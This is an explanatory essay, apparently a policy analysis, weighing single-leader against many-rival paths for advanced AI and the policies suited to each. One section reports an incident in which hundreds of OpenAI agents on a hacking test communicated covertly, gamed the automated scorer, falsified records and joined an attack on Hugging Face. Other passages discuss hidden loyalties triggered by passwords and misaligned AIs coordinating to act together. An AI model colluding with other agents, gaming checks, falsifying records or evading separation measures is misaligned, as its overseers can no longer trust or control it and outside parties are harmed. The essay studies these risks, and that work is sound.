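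More rivals also make a complete victory harder. If the leader has an independent 80 per cent chance of defeating each rival, it has a 33 per cent chance of defeating five and an 11 per cent chance of defeating ten. But if the rivals all share a weakness, the same attack may work on all of them, and the leader's chance of defeating them all could stay at 80 per cent. Differences between systems therefore matter for surviving an attack as well as for alignment.

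Restricting resources could also help. In one of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind, so the leader wins by a day. If scarce resources make the attack and the defence each take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the follower's defence is ready after 126.

These models predict whether rival AGIs survive one another, not whether people survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AGIs and humans would need a different model. They also warn that creating more AGI projects would make it harder for humanity to find and disable dangerous systems, or to agree not to build power-seeking AGI at all. Bargaining could also change the result, because several AGIs that could make unbreakable agreements might act as one power even though all of them had survived.

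### Why many developers might build the same flaw

Some alignment researchers expect advanced AI systems to resemble one another closely, even in a world with many developers. Training a model costs far more than running another copy, so most organisations will buy or rent an existing system. A state that refuses to depend on foreign AI may train its own, but it will probably copy a proven method because a failed training run would be extremely expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to help build new ones, which could pass on the same flaws. Developers who are more reckless may eventually be able to afford a system comparable to these, but by then the leading systems will be much more powerful.

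If these researchers are right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist at the same time. A 10 per cent chance of alignment would then mean a 10 per cent chance that nearly every system is aligned and a 90 per cent chance that nearly none is. There would be no aligned minority like the one in the thought experiment, and the first advanced system would matter almost as much as it does on a unipolar path. Misaligned systems with the same aims could also wait for a good moment and act together, so people might not get the warning that a single system acting too early would have given them.

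Critics point out that developers may all use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further for particular jobs) on very different data, which could give the models different goals. The reply is that a sufficiently general system will already have its goals before fine-tuning, which will only determine which task it does. Nobody can settle this yet, because it depends on how future systems acquire goals.

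Similar AIs might still fight, although their similarity makes cooperation easier to imagine. Humans are built alike and have wars, and two identical AIs could each want the same resources for themselves or their owners. People might also get a warning from a deceptive AI that was not yet competent enough to hide its deception.

### Do today's models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can test part of the similarity claim by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and whose questions usually had more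 choices, the corresponding figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, and also when both were more accurate. In the smaller set, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement. Agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The best systems were the most alike in their mistakes, which is worrying for anyone who expects rival companies' best systems to catch one another's errors.

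Some of this agreement may have a less worrying explanation. The questions that good models still get wrong may have especially tempting wrong answers, or the answer key may be mistaken. In either case, the agreement expected from random choice is too low a baseline.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for tempting answers and to find a better measure of difference than the name of the company. Compression programs work by finding repeated patterns, so if two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably share patterns. Tieman and Markou applied this test to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and removed the effect of how often each model used particular characters. Then they compared the models' mistakes on ten separate sets of questions.

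They scored shared mistakes on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, and the pairs with the most different patterns averaged 0.086. The scores barely differed when the pairs were sorted by how similar their answers were in meaning. So the kind of variety matters, and two models that phrase their ideas differently may be better checks on each other than two that come from different companies. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that making a model's patterns more unusual would make its mistakes more independent.

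The correction for tempting answers can hide a flaw shared by all systems, which is the kind that matters most for whether they fail together. Tieman and Markou estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the other models' mistakes, so if nearly every model makes the same error, their method treats most of that agreement as expected by chance. The method is still sensible for finding which pairs of models are unusually alike.

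Forecasts show even closer agreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, although that range comes from earlier research and not from people answering the same questions. If we average forecasts whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of r, then

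number of independent forecasters they are worth = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten would be worth about 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

Models can also be confident in the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models chose the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, each tended to repeat that answer when asked again. All four models in the comparison got the same six of the 46 questions wrong. The sample was small, and not every result was statistically significant.

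Shared errors can also spoil a check directly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. An inspector whose AI shares a blind spot with the system under inspection would have a similar problem.

None of these researchers measured whether the models share dangerous goals. Two systems could give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question but differ in whether they would help someone seize power, and models that make different factual mistakes might still learn the same bad goal from similar training. So the results are better evidence about how well AI systems would work as independent checkers than about how many would be aligned.

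### What hundreds of agents did in the Hugging Face incident

Systems can also fail together because they cooperate. Drexler's proposal for AIs to check one another works best if they cannot communicate privately. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents got around the measures that were supposed to keep them apart.

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what had happened between 7 and 13 July.

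OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking skills. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers did not know. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to find ways to cheat, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

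The agents divided up the work, and some helped the group by taking part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. They recognised that the attack was outside what they had been asked to do, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained records that the agents had falsified, though the falsifications it found were small tests. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

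Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. If 533 independent witnesses each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a crime, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99 per cent. But these agents had similar training, faced the same kind of test and could read one another's arguments for joining, so one agent's decision was a good guide to another's.

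The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that were already using an unauthorised message board, which most agents in the experiment never did, so it does not mean that nine out of ten AI agents would join an attack. The agents also had no instruction to watch one another and no reward for reporting misconduct, and Drexler would provide both. The incident is stronger evidence that keeping agents separate can fail than that properly rewarded checkers would collude.

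METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and METR and OpenAI agreed to limit it to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though METR said the removals were not important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts because they had so many, and they warned that it was often unreliable. They did not examine how the agents acquired these tendencies in training.

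All the agents came from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a single internal model and roughly 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore little evidence about whether Anthropic's or Google's systems would have joined OpenAI's agents or reported them. A rival's system might have different goals, and its owner would have a commercial reason to expose OpenAI. But these differences would offer less protection if the rival's system had learned the same habit of helping other AIs, which nobody has yet tested on a comparable scale.

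## Which measures help on one path and harm on the other

Nobody has tested whether rival companies' AIs would report one another's misbehavior or join in it. But governments already have to decide which models companies may publish, who may buy chips and how much security to require. The table shows what nine measures would do on each path. It assumes that a single leader would be careful and not want to rule everyone else. If the leader were reckless or hungry for power, people would want its rivals to catch up, and most of the second column would change.

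| Measure | If one careful project leads | If many projects compete | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Stops a thief from ending the lead | Keeps strong AI from groups that nobody can bargain with | Both paths |
| Testing for hidden loyalties | Stops one person from secretly controlling the only strong AI | Stops one person from secretly controlling several "rivals" | Both paths |
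| Verifying computing use | Does little once nobody can enforce a finding against the leader | Lets rivals trust an agreed limit | Many rivals only |
| Agreeing when a winner must stop | Limits what the winner does with its lead | Does little, because nobody has won | Single leader only |
| Speeding up the leader | Gives it more time to be careful later | Makes its rivals hurry | Opposite effects |
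| Keeping research secret | Protects the lead | Hides dangers and misconduct | Opposite effects |
| Export controls on chips | Lengthen the lead | Weaken a counterweight and give it reason to hurry | Opposite effects |
| Making the leader share access | Shortens the lead | Keeps rivals close enough to resist | Opposite effects |
| Releasing model weights | Gives much of the lead away for good | Gives people AI that nobody can switch off | Opposite effects |

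### Security, loyalty tests and inspections

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They therefore favor work that helps in both cases, such as better information security and reliable ways to stop AI from having secret loyalties.

Model theft does different damage on the two paths. When one careful project leads, its closest rival gains a great deal by stealing its model. When many projects compete, the main rivals already have models nearly as good, and the most dangerous thief may be a terrorist group that could not have trained one itself. Good security protects against both kinds of thief, but it achieves little if another company publishes an equally capable model.

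Testers can already look for simple forms of disloyalty. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* mentions independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. This may be an accident of training, and it is far less serious than helping someone seize power. But testers could look for more serious disloyalty in the same way, by giving a model identical tasks and changing only whom it seems to be working for. They would probably miss a loyalty that stayed hidden until someone gave the model a password.

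Inspections of computing use work only if someone can act on the results. For example, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that competing companies might need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. If inspectors find an unapproved training run, a government can shut it down, and rival states can retaliate or leave an agreement. Once one project can defeat everyone else, nobody can act effectively on a report against it. The winner could use the same cameras and chip records to police everyone else, but it would be enforcing its own rules.

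### Releasing model weights

A customer who runs a published model on their own machines can keep using it without the developer's permission. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, which it could not have done if they had been running their own copies.

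Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, and other developers can build on the model. Supporters of a multipolar world see this as a strong argument for open weights. For a careful leader it is the main objection, because the leader may discover a danger after publishing and the other developers may be less careful.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter also signed by Meta, Microsoft and other companies, argues that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that defenders need AI comparable to what attackers have. The signatories admit that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Some signatories profit from open models. The argument about defence is stronger for software, which owners can repair quickly, than for biology.

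In biology, open models had almost caught up with closed ones by August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge before publishing it, and the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other open models scored about the same. Publishing gpt-oss-120b may have added to the danger, but withholding it would not have kept similar models from an attacker.

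A developer therefore needs to consider whom it would delay by withholding a model, not only how capable the model is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if attackers can easily find a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can respond faster to one than to the other.

One compromise is to publish models late. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favours open models that trail the best closed ones by a year or two, which gives people time to prepare for large risks. If open models seemed likely to catch up, the paper would require developers to give defenders access to a new model for a period before releasing its weights. It describes the lag of a year or two as the status quo, but by September 2026 Xiaomi's open model was only about three months behind the leader, judging by that autumn's pace of progress on the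 Artificial Analysis index. If that index is a fair guide, a one-year delay would now be a real restriction.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes letting developers release more of a model as they demonstrate that it is safe. This would work as long as some strong models were shown to be safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anthropic had said that it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, so it is unclear how many future models it would support releasing.

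Open models might also slow the leader by taking its customers. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which loses sales to open models, called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more advanced models. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, slower investment would hurt a careful leader but suit people who want everyone to slow down.

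No country can control access to open models by restricting only its own companies. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese in October 2026. The administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had not restricted that use. If the United States banned only American open models, developers could still download Chinese ones.

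### Export controls on chips

Chip controls give a careful leader more time by slowing its rivals. Evidence from China fits this, though it does not prove that the controls caused the gap. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have passed 10²⁶.

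Just Security argues that export controls can buy time but no longer determine who leads, because innovation spreads around the world through open models and the developers who adapt them. A Chinese company may lack the chips for the largest training runs but still download or adapt a very good open model. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule had this weakness, because it controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones.

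On a multipolar path, chip export controls weaken China, the country best able to resist an American winner. They also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, the United States can no longer threaten to cut off its supply. A government that fears it will never catch up may be more willing to sabotage the leader.

The American rule of November 2026 closed a gap in earlier controls, which Chinese companies could avoid by renting chips abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China, Russia and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. OpenAI has over 2,000 times as much, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those of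 the leading companies. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the rule also counts linked data centres together, so a customer cannot avoid it by dividing work among several sites.

To comply, data centres have to find out who owns or controls their customers. Malaysia separately plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Such records could later help inspectors check compliance with a treaty between the United States and China. A government that expects several powers to survive might therefore one day relax the limits on sales but keep the records.

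### Secrecy, speed and compulsory sharing

The argument for secrecy is that a careful leader should avoid teaching its rivals. But outsiders who know nothing about a project cannot tell whether it is safe or whether the people running it are planning a coup. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects to a few private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He proposes a "research commons" with enough resources to compete.

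A company could avoid some of this conflict by keeping its training methods secret but publishing its safety test results and letting inspectors see its unreleased models. Rivals would then learn how powerful its AI was without learning how to build it. But that knowledge can also be harmful, since in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it is only just ahead takes fewer precautions.

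A race between secret projects would also favour governments that are willing to restrict their researchers' movements and read their messages. Outsiders may respond slowly even after an insider reveals a project. After a defector revealed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, two years passed before foreign governments inspected it.

Speeding up the leader helps only if the leader later spends the extra time on safety and its rivals do not speed up too. A rule that makes the leader share its AI takes away some of that time. On a multipolar path, the same rule lets rivals defend themselves and do research of similar quality to the leader's. The Manhattan Institute suggests a bargain in which American laboratories could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would regularly release capable open models that had passed independent risk evaluations.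 This would give outsiders good AI while letting the laboratories keep their best systems private, but the laboratories could not take back anything they had published.

Forethought's proposal for cheap access to the leader's models would be easier to reverse. But customers would depend on the leader's servers, and a government could cut them off, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. It is also unclear whom an American company may share its best models with. As of mid-October, the Trump administration had not published its framework for approving models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies would have more trouble checking what American AI can do.

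### Two opposite lists, and a pause after winning

One essay on how nations might survive the arrival of superintelligence lists different policies for each path. A country that wants to win alone needs secrecy, speed, heavy investment in military research and extreme hawkishness. Countries that want to share power need verification, openness, public awareness of the danger, multinational agreements and trust between nuclear powers. A government that tried to follow both lists would undermine itself, because its secret military work would destroy the trust its diplomats were trying to build.

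The essay also estimates how each attempt would end:

| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it attempts this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | About 17% |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

That leaves a 58 per cent chance of catastrophe, which includes AI taking power from people. The essay gives general reasons to expect a solo attempt to be more dangerous, such as less time for safety work, but the fractions are guesses, not derived from data or a model, and the ranking depends on them. If both kinds of attempt had a 50 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the successful unipolar outcome would be more likely, at 33 per cent against 17 per cent for the multipolar one. The essay also counts a single, jointly run superintelligence project as multipolar, though someone counting projects would call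 it unipolar.

Another proposal starts from the expectation that one country or coalition will eventually be able to disarm all the others. At that point, it would no longer need to race, so it should pause for a long time instead of continuing towards AI that people cannot understand. The proposal suggests fixing a date for the next step in advance, perhaps a century later, so that the pause does not last forever by default.

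The argument is that keeping the peace is a much narrower job than building superintelligence. An enormous number of AIs about as capable as skilled people might be enough to find and stop secret AI projects. Developers would have to make these AIs trustworthy, but not each more capable generation after them. In the proposal, this pause is a fallback, and an earlier one would be better.

Critics reply that asking for a pause today would be simpler and safer. A winner might also use the pause to stay in power, since the people who won the race would still be ambitious after it ended. The peacekeeping AIs would need enough force to stop even a major power from leaving the agreement, so they would be hard to correct if they became untrustworthy.

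A single winner is not inevitable either. Around 1950, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseen happened, the century would end with a world government, a collapse in population or the end of human life. None of these came about. Supporters of the proposal answer that the military balance lasted partly because weapons technology slowed down, and that AI is likely to speed it up. Others give more credit to arms control, which Russell did not expect.

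A commitment to pause would be most useful if the leading projects made it now, before any of them knew it would win. They could agree on a level of capability at which the winner must stop, and give outsiders the means to check that it has. But a project powerful enough to disarm everyone could still break this promise, just as it could break a promise not to dominate other countries.

### A worked decision with invented numbers

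Suppose a government is considering a rule that makes the leading company sell its rivals access to its best models. On an arbitrary scale, the rule is worth −2 if one careful project leads and +1 if many compete. If p is the chance of a single leader, then

expected value = −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p.

The rule is therefore worth adopting only if the chance of a single leader is below one third. At 25 per cent its expected value is 0.25, and at 40 per cent it is −0.2. If the harm were −4 instead of −2, the chance would have to be below one fifth.

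This calculation treats p as fixed, but the purpose of the rule is to keep rivals close. Say the chance of a single leader is 40 per cent without the rule and 25 per cent with it. The government also has to consider how good each path would be without the rule's direct benefits and costs:

value of the rule = 1 − 3 × (chance with the rule) + (fall in the chance) × (value of many rivals − value of a single leader).

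If the two paths are equally good, the last part is zero and the rule is worth 0.25, so it is worth adopting even though the simpler calculation gave −0.2. But if a single careful leader would be better by 3, the last part is 0.15 × −3, or −0.45, and the rule is worth −0.2 again. The government should reject the rule if it thinks a single careful leader is better by more than about 1.7.

The rule could also make a single leader more likely, because a leader that did not want to help its rivals might develop its best models in secret so that regulators did not know what it had to share. If this raised the chance of a single leader from 30 to 35 per cent, and the paths were otherwise equally good, the value of the rule would be −0.05, rather than the 0.1 it appears to be when this effect is ignored.

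### What can wait and what cannot

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, unlike a rule about access, which a government can repeal. Suppose publishing is worth −2 if one careful project leads and +1 if many compete, and the chance of a single leader is 30 per cent. Publishing now is then worth 0.1 on average. If the path will become clear within a year, the developer can wait and publish only if many projects are competing, which is worth 0.7 on average. Even if the delay reduces this by 0.2, waiting is worth 0.5. The developer should therefore wait, even though publishing now is better than never publishing when the chance of a single leader is below one third.

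Developers can often delay publishing research methods for the same reason. Governments can relax chip controls later, but they cannot easily recover chips they have let companies sell abroad. Renting out computing power is easier to stop. Merging laboratories is hard to undo once the staff work together and the company that employed them no longer exists.

Some measures have to come early because they lose most of their value later. Better security does not protect weights that a spy has already copied. Testers should look for hidden loyalties before a model helps train its successors, because the model might pass those loyalties on. Manufacturers have to build verification devices into chips before selling them, or inspectors will face years of older chips that lack the devices.

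Announcing a restriction too early can cause what it is meant to prevent. In October 2026, China proposed requiring licences to export AI models above certain thresholds, including 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The draft exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the rule becomes final. China required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, but it is unclear how many releases the final rule would prevent. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences.

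Withholding a model can also become irreversible. People who worry about attackers would leave the strongest AI in a few hands at first, because even good defences take time to install and because releasing a model, unlike withholding it, can't be undone. But if the holders use that time to become too powerful to overrule, nobody will be able to make them share it. A government that chooses to wait should therefore set a date for reviewing the decision and make sure that courts, rival companies or other countries will still be able to enforce the result.
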